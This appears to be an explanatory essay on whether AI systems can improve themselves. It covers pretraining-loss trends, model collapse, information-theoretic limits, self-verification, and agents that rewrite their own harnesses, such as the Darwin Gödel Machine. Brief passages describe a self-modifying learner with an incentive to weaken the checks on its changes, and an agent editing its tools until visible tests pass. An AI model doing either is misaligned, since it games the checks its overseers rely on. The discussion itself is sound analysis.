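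Changing the model while keeping the harness the same tests how much of the credit belongs to the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the models have not seen. With the same minimal harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, according to the Infobae columnist. Harnesses adapted to particular models raised scores further, but the main gain came from the new models. Companies use symbolic programs to score models during training, so Marcus could still claim part of the credit there.

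### The record of pretraining loss

For years, outsiders had to guess whether scaling was still improving models, because the companies kept their loss figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Up to that point, Marcus looks largely right about pretraining at OpenAI.

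The models nevertheless improved a great deal in those years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic, where the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws is now chief science officer. Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines results from many tests of ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

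| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 were more capable because OpenAI had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. That supports Marcus's claim that pretraining alone was not enough. It gives less support to his claim that symbolic methods made up the shortfall, because the model that learns from the reward is still a neural network, even though the verifier that supplies the reward may be symbolic.

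Then the loss began to fall quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) concluded that pretraining has not levelled off.

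When Marcus wrote in June that pure deep learning had largely hit a wall, OpenAI's pretraining had already been speeding up for months, though he could not have seen the data. But the speed-up doesn't show that pure scaling works, because better methods and data must have produced much of the improvement. On the 2020 curve, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly forty times the computing power, and most of that fall happened within a year. OpenAI credits long-term research as well as computing power, and automation only partly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and often far fewer, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports from a post by the company's chief architect.

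OpenAI's curve comes from a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, the same loss per token means better prediction per character, so the flat stretch may hide some early progress. Longer tokens would not explain the fall in 2026, though. Indexes of ability show no matching break, and METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason. The sample is also all code, and LeCun has always granted that language models are good at code, so a lower loss there is no evidence of how well they handle the physical world.

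### Proofs that nobody had written

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

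These results count against part of LeCun's argument. He told Manyika that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet, but no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His explanation in Seoul, that mathematics involves predictable sequences, isn't convincing either, because mathematicians had failed to find this sequence for more than 160 years. A better explanation, as with AlphaProof, is that a computer can check a proof. LeCun made the same point when he told Manyika that a system can rate itself if its outputs are programs or proofs. A model working with a proof checker has both parts he thinks intelligent search needs, one to propose answers and one to evaluate them.

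Marcus can also cite the proof checker Lean in support of his view. Lean is a symbolic program, so a system in which a neural network proposes proofs and Lean checks them is clearly neurosymbolic. His claim that general intelligence needs new ideas is harder to defend, because AI systems have started to produce new ideas in mathematics, though a person was involved in the best-known case. But AI research has no equivalent of Lean that could verify a new network design in advance, so somebody has to train a network and see how well it performs.

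### When scaling is not enough

Many specialists also doubt that scaling is enough. In a March 2025 survey of 475 of them, cited by the Infobae columnist, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to general intelligence. The question covered only scaling as a method of improvement, not whether the resulting models could help researchers find a better one.

Scaling increases C in the scaling law, which moves a model along a fixed curve. Research can lower C_0, so that the same computing power gives a lower loss, or replace the transformer, and with it the whole curve. A language model could help with this research without becoming generally intelligent itself. It could help design a better successor, such as a JEPA-style system that makes language models obsolete, and LeCun would still be right that scaling was never enough.

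LeCun's view of future science allows for this. He expects AI systems to work like doctoral students under a human adviser for a long time, even if they become better than people at research. When Manyika asked whether the adviser would then limit the science, LeCun said no, because students sometimes have ideas that their adviser had not thought of. He does think AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. Pachocki suspects that simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could uncover a large number of them as soon as 2027. His company would benefit if that happened, but AI's work in mathematics makes the forecast hard to dismiss.

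Like Patel's complaint about learning on the job, LeCun's and Marcus's doubts imply a limit on self-improvement only if AI research needs what language models lack. It probably doesn't need physical understanding, since most AI research consists of code, mathematics and experiments on computers. It is more likely to need reliability, Marcus's main concern. But while a model that handles refunds has to be right nearly every time, a researcher can be wrong very often if the tests are good. If only one idea in a hundred works, a system that tries 500 independent ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If each test takes a thousand processors for a week, though, few companies could afford all 500, and the system would need good judgment about which ideas to try first.

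## What do mathematical results say about a system that learns from its own output?

A system with good judgment could pick out the promising ideas without testing all 500. It could also grade its own work, train on the best of it and repeat. Some mathematical results seem to show that such a system must get worse, while others show that it can improve for a while. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether anything selects the good outputs and where corrections come from.

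### Model collapse

Suppose a model outputs bird names, each in proportion to how often birdwatchers see that bird. A researcher takes a sample of 100 names from the model and builds a second model that copies the frequencies in that sample. The researcher then builds a third model in the same way from 100 of the second model's names, and so on.

Let D be the chance that two names from a model are different. When the second model produces two names, it in effect picks two entries from its list of 100. One time in 100 it picks the same entry twice, and the names match. Otherwise the two entries were separate draws from the first model, so they differ with probability D. With N names in the sample, the expected value of D therefore shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

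$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\mathbb{E}[D_t]$$

When N is 100, D halves in about 69 generations. *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses this calculation to study self-training.

Rare birds tend to disappear first. A bird that makes up 1% of sightings has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and after that no later model can produce its name. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, each bird's frequency stays correct, but each run ends with a model that produces only one bird's name, and chance determines which one.

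Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Bigger samples slow it down. With a million names, D takes about 693,000 generations to halve. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version that the network could represent. Bigger samples don't remove these errors. According to the review, collapse typically shows up within a few generations if each one gets too little fresh real data.

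In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained on the output of earlier models got worse from one generation to the next. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error stays within a fixed bound if researchers add each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

The bird example shows why. Suppose the researcher keeps the first 100 names, adds 100 new ones in each generation, and fits the next model to the whole pool. As the pool grows, each new batch changes it less. The factor for generation t becomes 1 − 1/(N(t+1)²), and the total loss of variety from multiplying these factors is only about 0.6%, however long the process runs.

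*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites a third 2024 result, by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same total amount of data, all of it real. By that standard, a model trained on one million real examples and nine million synthetic ones can count as collapsed even if the synthetic examples did it no harm, because a model trained on ten million real examples might do much better. Comparing a model with its predecessor is more useful for judging self-improvement.

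Companies train their models differently. They mix the output of earlier models with plenty of outside data, as with GPT-6 Astra. Another difference is that the models in the bird example copy whatever they get, without separating good output from bad.

### The data-processing inequality

A more general objection comes from information theory. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that someone loses, on average, by learning Y. Suppose Z depends on X only through Y, as a copy of a photograph depends on the scene only through the photograph. The data-processing inequality then states that

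$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

If a coin is hidden under one of eight cups, there are three bits of uncertainty about where it is. A witness's note that narrows it down to two cups provides two of those bits. A model trained on the note could write a thousand essays about the coin, and a second model could learn from the essays, but neither could do better than guess between the two cups. Adding random choices along the way would not help.

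The learner could find the coin by looking under either cup, or by guessing and having a grader say only whether the guess was right. In both cases the learner gets information about the coin from something other than the note, so the chain that the theorem assumes is broken. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this point about synthetic data in general. The inequality applies to a pipeline that receives no outside information, and verifiers, environments and fixed references can supply such information.

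The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to make information usable. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so computing them adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it still helps someone who needs them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computing power, and shows that for them computation can create usable information from data they already have. Mathematics is the clearest case. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis starts from axioms that are in any large training set, so the inequality didn't rule it out.

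Zenil and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation on a small scale. They used 48 hidden rules, each of which produced a string of ones and zeros. A program was given the first 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. Its predictions improved as it searched through longer candidate rules, even though it received no new evidence. At the largest search budget, the most accurate method got 74.8% of the digits right. A small transformer trained on the same 16 digits got 54.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The search program had an advantage over the transformer because its candidates came from the same four families as the hidden rules. But its improvement with a bigger search still shows that a learner can get more out of fixed data by using more computation.

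### A shrinking share of outside data

The first version of this paper, from January 2026, made the much stronger claim that a system improving itself without limit would have to rely more and more on its own output, so the share of outside data would tend to zero. With nothing to pull it back toward reality, the model would then degenerate. The revised version withdraws the claim that a vanishing share of outside data is enough to cause degeneration.

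To see why, call the share of outside data in generation t a_t. If each model fits its mixture of outside data and earlier output perfectly, each generation removes a fraction a_t of the error that is left. After n generations, the part of the initial error that remains is

$$\beta_n = (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_n)$$

The table compares two ways for the share to shrink.

| Generations | Error left if a_t = 1/(t+1) | Error left if a_t = 1/(t+1)² |
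|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 |

The share of outside data tends to zero in both columns. In the first, the fraction of the initial error that remains is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which simplifies to 1/(n+1) and tends to zero. In the second, half of the initial error never goes away. The error disappears exactly when the shares add up to infinity, which they can do even while tending to zero.

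The product covers only the initial error, but each generation also adds sampling error, as in the bird example. If the share of outside data falls as 1/(t+1) and the samples stay the same size, the new errors build up faster than the outside data can correct them. These errors die away if the samples grow faster than the number of generations, but then the amount of outside data has to rise even while its share falls.

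### Working without people

Zenil and colleagues also distinguish working without people from working without outside correction, which the first version had treated as the same thing. A robot laboratory that chose its own experiments and read its own instruments would work without people but would still have outside correction, since a measurement can prove it wrong. A model that writes and grades its own training examples may have lost outside correction, even if people still start every training run. Several models that learn only from one another can have the same problem, because they can converge on the same mistake.

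A second experiment with hidden rules compares the two situations. Each learner started with eight digits and went through 14 rounds. One learner added its own predictions to its evidence. It stayed at 53.8% accuracy on later digits and found the exact rule in one of 48 cases. Another received one true digit from a random position in each round and found the rule in 42 cases. A third could choose which digit to see and found the rule every time. All three were consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the first learner could not have noticed from its own records that anything was wrong.

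The "verifier" here supplies true data, so it was almost certain to help. The third learner, which also controlled its own data, found the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for the second. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the gain from having true answers at all.

According to the paper's subtitle, the singularity, a runaway process of self-improvement, is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". The paper defines this term by what a system does, which is to propose an explicit program, equation or other mechanism and test what follows from it. A neural network that does this counts, as does a language model that writes a program and runs it against measurements. This makes the requirement much less demanding than the subtitle suggests, and less like Marcus's position than it sounds.

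### When judging is easier than answering

A model can sometimes correct itself because recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers right and then judges its own work. If it accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it keeps 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are correct. Training on them could make the model much better. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, selection doesn't raise the share of correct answers, however strict it is.

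Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from selection the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and û_g is the judge's score. The function w turns the score into a weight, for instance by keeping or discarding the answer, and J is the true accuracy. When f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model can learn something from its own scores.

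Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models of several sizes, had models judge the answers, and measured how much selecting answers by those judgments improved accuracy. On trivia, the gain was below one percentage point at every size, even for a model with 72 billion weights that got 41% of the questions right. Recognizing the correct answer to a trivia question mostly requires knowing it already. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking is easy in principle, the same model got 8.8% right, and selection raised this by 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing because they couldn't check the solutions reliably.

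The gains also ran out. When models trained repeatedly on their own selected answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts, because selection had removed rare correct answers along with the mistakes.

These 2024 models were much weaker than today's. The gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, grew with the computing power used in pretraining, so current models can probably gain more from judging themselves. But the gains ran out at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights, which suggests that size alone doesn't make them last longer.

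A model can also judge its answers by attempting a question many times and choosing the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds a positive gap from this majority voting on several sets of test questions. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among six wrong ones, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong, and training on it will teach the model to give that wrong answer more often.

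### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality prevents a model from gaining information by learning from its own judgment, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can get better at using the information it already has. They call this "sharpening". In the simplest version, the model's score for an answer is the probability it gives to the answer's whole text.

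Suppose a model starts a proof by induction with probability 0.6 and by contradiction with probability 0.4. If it starts by induction, ten continuations are equally likely. If it starts by contradiction, it produces one particular proof nine times in ten. That proof has a total probability of 0.36, compared with 0.06 for each of the induction continuations. But a model that always takes the most likely next step will start by induction, so it never produces that proof. Finding the most probable text can be extremely hard in general, even though computing the probability of a given text is easy.

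Sharpening uses this difference. The model writes N answers to each question, the software keeps the one with the highest probability, and further training teaches the model to give that answer straight away. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, with 50 answers per question, and it often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Training on the selected answers also worked in the cases they tested.

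They also prove a limit. The number of samples that this kind of method needs, in the worst case, grows in proportion to

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where π is the original model's probability and y* is the answer it rates highest. For the proof above, C is about 2.8. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, the method needs something like a million samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can get around this limit, but only if the problem has enough structure to guide the search.

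Sharpening also keeps the original model's scores as its target. Once a model reliably gives the answers it scored highest, further training on the same scores won't improve it, and if it scored a popular misconception highest, it will now repeat the misconception with more confidence. Sharpening can still matter for further progress, because a model that needs one attempt at a problem instead of 50 has computing power left over for harder problems.

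### When a learner can change how it learns

In all of these results, people choose the learning method and the learner cannot change it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that can change its method, including its architecture, its update rule and the rule by which it approves changes. They ask when such a learner keeps a standard guarantee of learning theory, which is that given enough examples from any source, it will probably do almost as well as the best predictor available to it.

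Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all predictors the learner could reach by changing itself has a VC dimension below some fixed number. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of predictors is. It is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way.

Their example is a learner that separates two kinds of points with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. With 20 examples, it can keep going until it reaches degree 19, when it can fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score is then no evidence that it will classify the next example correctly, even though every change looked like an improvement when the learner made it. A programming agent that keeps editing its own tools until the visible tests pass runs the same risk.

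They propose two checks on every change. The new predictor must have a clearly lower error on separate validation data, and it must belong to a set whose VC dimension is at most K, which someone fixes in advance. The required margin is 2ε + τ, where τ is the real improvement demanded and, leaving out constants,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for n validation examples and a failure probability of δ. With a million examples and K at 100, ε is about one percentage point, so a change must lower the measured error by two points plus τ. With K at 10,000, it must lower it by 20 points plus τ. Every accepted change then brings a real improvement of at least τ, which also limits how many there can be. A learner that starts with a 30% error and could at best reach 10% can make at most 20 changes of one point each.

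The guarantee fails if the learner can weaken the checks, and a learner that optimizes for a higher score may have an incentive to weaken them. The learner must therefore be unable to change the checks, or every change to them must pass a similar check. So more control over its training conditions can make a learner worse, and some fixed conditions can help it keep improving. The agent that Dupoux and colleagues propose also has a fixed controller, though for different reasons.

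The theorem shows when a guarantee of learning is lost, but a system can learn well without one. Networks with billions of weights have a VC dimension in the billions or more, so a million validation examples could not satisfy the formula, yet such networks work well on new examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by testing each change on fresh data, because comparing two finished models doesn't require a limit on the range of models the learner could have produced.

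### What changes with a verifier

Real systems that use verifiers violate the assumptions behind most of these limits. The bird models copy everything, but a system with a verifier discards its failures. The judge in sharpening has no information beyond the model's own, whereas a program test can reject an answer to which the model gave a high probability. The two-check theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source, but an agent that picks harder problems as it improves changes the source.

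In the first version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues made an exception for verifiers that are always right, such as the rules of a board game when a program plays against itself. An imperfect verifier can also be useful, as the example with 20 right answers shows, but it has to be much better when right answers are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are right, the same judge keeps 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so 8% of what it keeps is correct. For 99% to be correct, it could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

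Verifiers also differ in what information they add. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so its results are already implied by those rules, but it catches errors that the model would miss. An experiment can provide information that reasoning about the existing data could not. Training a small network to see whether a new method works is one such experiment. An AI system that planned these runs, carried them out and learned from the results would not be a closed loop, even if no person took part.

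A verifier still can't select a good answer that never appears. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem, even a perfect proof checker will reject nearly every attempt, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. The model then needs easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or a better way of searching, and someone or something has to supply either one.

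## How much can a model improve through tools and memory while its weights stay fixed?

A problem that a model would otherwise solve only once in a billion attempts may become easy if the model can write a program for part of it, look up a missing fact or split it into smaller problems. None of these methods requires changing the model's weights.

### Longer reasoning, tests and notes

The simplest method is longer reasoning. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation before answering. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a finding that using extra computation for revision and search while a model works on a problem can help more than using a larger model.

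Revision is much less useful when nothing outside the model shows where the mistake is. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts can make the answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to improve faithfulness to the original.

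External programs can do part of a model's work, such as arithmetic, and can also supply feedback the model lacks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback matters on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Three models averaged about 68% with one attempt per task. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five attempts and picked the best itself, and to 82.0% when the benchmark's own tests picked instead.

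If every attempt at every task had the same 67.6% chance of success, five attempts would be enough for

$$1 - (1 - 0.676)^5 \approx 99.6\%$$

of the tasks. The real figure is far lower because the models kept failing at the same tasks. More attempts help with mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, and do little about tasks it cannot yet do.

Notes can carry a lesson from one task to the next, and so can skills, which are saved instructions or small programs for common jobs. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a model improving another agent's harness kept rediscovering similar fixes unless it had a log of earlier edits and their results. But Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that adding a rule after each failure produces instruction files that keep growing and start to contradict themselves, partly because many failures are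 one-off slips that need no rule.

Several copies of a model can also divide a job or review each other's work. The harness organizes all of this, so an agent that can rewrite its harness can change how it reasons, what it remembers, which tools it uses and when other copies check its work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change helps. Real AI systems cannot produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test and keeps earlier versions to build on, as in biological evolution.

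The machine starts with a single coding agent, a small Python program built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple to leave room for improvement. The machine then repeats the following loop 80 times.

1. It picks a parent from the archive of agents made so far.
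2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written up like a feature request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

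The chance of picking an agent as parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight is down to 0.1, which is still about twice the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks. The machine therefore favors good agents but keeps going back to neglected ones. This paid off on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, where the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

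Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent, rather than improved agents, wrote all the changes. The second had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The third had an archive but always built on the best agent in it. Polyglot, the other benchmark in the table, contains programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
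|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that came afterward, and the agent hardly improved. Letting improved agents write the changes also helped, but 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench were possible with only the original agent writing them. So most of that gain did not depend on the agent getting better at making improvements.

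The remainder shows some evidence of compounding. In the full machine, 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents seem to have been better at making working successors. Three runs of the full machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps of eight and ten points there are unlikely to be just luck. The budgets weren't equal, though. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the run with a fixed improver and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

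The machine also had outside help. o1, the model used to find improvements, had access to the benchmark's private tests, which the agents did not. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorized answers. But the agents' part in improving themselves was limited to writing the code, since o1 made the diagnosis and people had fixed the tests and the rules for choosing parents in advance.

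### Which gains come from the model?

Most of the changes were ordinary software engineering. Agents learned to view files by line number, replace a single passage, and take earlier attempts into account. They also learned to make several attempts and have another model choose the best. Some of the gain therefore comes from repeated attempts, a feature that a programmer could have added in a few hours.

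Zhang and colleagues then tested other models in the best harness from the SWE-bench run. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The newer Claude did no better than the older one in the starting harness but scored nearly ten points higher in the improved one, so a poor harness can evidently prevent a model from using most of its ability.

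The Polyglot results are much less impressive. The harness that the machine developed there for o3-mini added only 1.3 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and 1.2 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, which seems generous. The changes probably fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

Polyglot also allows a direct comparison between a better harness and a better model. On the full benchmark, 80 rounds of harness changes took o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% in the unimproved starting harness. Changing the model was worth slightly more than the whole search, and it took no search at all. (The full benchmark also gives a lower figure than the 38.0% in the table, because the machine had picked its best agent on a small set of tasks and part of that score was good fortune.)

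Human engineers had also built an open-source harness around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks, against 50.0% for the machine's best agent. Two similar scores from very different design processes don't prove there is a ceiling, and the best commercial agents of the time did better, but the scores fit the pattern. A good harness brings out what a model can do, and further gains then depend largely on a better model. Harnesses matter, as Marcus says, but most of the rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, came from newer models.

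### Harnesses in 2026

Researchers have since built many systems in which a model improves a harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a frozen model studies its own failures and proposes small edits to the harness it runs in, so no stronger model is involved. *HarnessPro* (2026) replaces answer keys with tests that a language model writes. It reports better performance at lower running cost on three benchmarks.

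Wang, Zhu and colleagues doubted that such gains came from better harnesses. They tested the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to improve its harness, though it also tried the result on another benchmark. Wang and Zhu's team gave several methods the same budget of five rounds. With the benchmark's tests available as feedback, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, and the original solved 67.6%. Simply making five attempts at each task solved 82.0%. Without the tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. It also generalized poorly to tasks that hadn't been used to evolve it.

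The comparison slightly understates the value of harness evolution. Making five attempts requires five runs on every new task, plus tests to choose among them, whereas a better harness can keep helping without that extra computation. Even so, a gain of two points that hardly carries over to new tasks has little value.

In long games, by contrast, when the agent revised its harness for a particular game, it beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar rules, plenty of room for improvement and detailed scores along the way.

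The best evidence for revising a harness during a task comes from *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents four hours to make real software run faster without changing what it computes. An agent can call for a review at any point. A supervising program then pauses the task while the agent reads the record of its work and edits its harness. The supervisor checks the new version, loads it and resumes the task where it stopped. If the new harness crashes, the supervisor restores the old one.

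All versions used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 50 tasks with three runs each. The table shows the running time that remained, calculated from the average speedups.

| Harness | Running time (original = 100) | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 69 | $23.22 |
| Improved beforehand on other tasks | 78 | $24.56 |
| Revised between attempts by an outside controller | 65 | $12.98 |
| Revised by the agent during the task | 59 | $16.43 |

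Agents that revised their own harness got better results than agents with a frozen harness and cost 29% less. They typically held five reviews, which took about 2% of the time and 14% of the money. They also kept improving late in the task, when the other agents had nearly stopped. In a smaller trial on 14 tasks, agents did worse if they had to hold reviews every half hour or could edit only certain parts of the harness.

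The harness that had improved on other tasks was the only one that did worse than the frozen harness. Each run with it cost at least $33.73, including preparation. So the agents could learn a good deal about their current task, but the attempt to turn such lessons into a generally better harness failed. Every run also started from the same initial harness, so whatever an agent had learned in four hours did not help with the next task.

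Shah and Kathrotia reach a different conclusion about how much an agent should be free to edit. In their software repair experiments, complete rewrites did worse than separate changes to individual modules, each checked on tasks that the search had not used. The two findings are easy to reconcile, because a harness can be too specialized only if it has to work on many jobs.

### Where is the ceiling?

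In principle, a model with fixed weights has no obvious limit on how much it can improve, because it can write and run any program, including one that trains another neural network. Zhang and colleagues describe the possibility of agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this out because of the computing power it would take. In practice, improvement is limited by the ideas the model can generate, the results it can check and the resources it has.

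Shah and Kathrotia give a useful rule for deciding whether the harness or the model is causing a failure. If an agent identifies the right repair in its reasoning, but the editing tool rejects it or the agent stops before running the tests, a better harness should help. If the tools work and the agent has all the information in view but still gets the logic wrong on every attempt, the model is the limit, and further changes to the harness waste money.

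A model also has to be good enough to find the faults in a harness. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* calls diagnosis the bottleneck and recommends using a leading model to propose changes to a small model's harness. The small model can then become much more useful without any change to its weights, but the improvement comes from the stronger model. A leading model that works on its own harness has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to learn from tests and experiments, which are plentiful only for some kinds of work. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check for free.

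They also point out that additions to a model's harness use tokens every time the model reads them. If an agent has saved 500 lessons of 200 tokens each and reads them all at each of 100 steps, that adds ten million tokens to a single task. The agent could look up only the relevant lessons, but recognizing them can be difficult in an unfamiliar situation. Training can move a lesson into the weights, where it takes up no room in the context, but this means changing the weights.

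*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, offers the best evidence that harness gains can compound. Its agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. On paper-reviewing and robotics tasks, they developed a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The resulting procedure then worked well in a different field, grading math olympiad answers, and nearly all of the benefit came from the procedure rather than from the agents it had already produced. Improvements from one field could also build on those from another. The paper does not claim that improvement accelerated or could continue without limit, and nobody else seems to have shown this for a frozen model.

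### People and their tools

Nobody can redesign their own brain, and human brains have probably changed little since people began to write about 5,000 years ago. Yet writing, instruments and institutions now let people cure infections and land on the Moon. By analogy, fixed weights probably need not hold back a machine with good tools.

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). He argued that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He wrote that no individual could build an AI greater than themselves, and that no single AI will either, because civilization as a whole does this kind of work.

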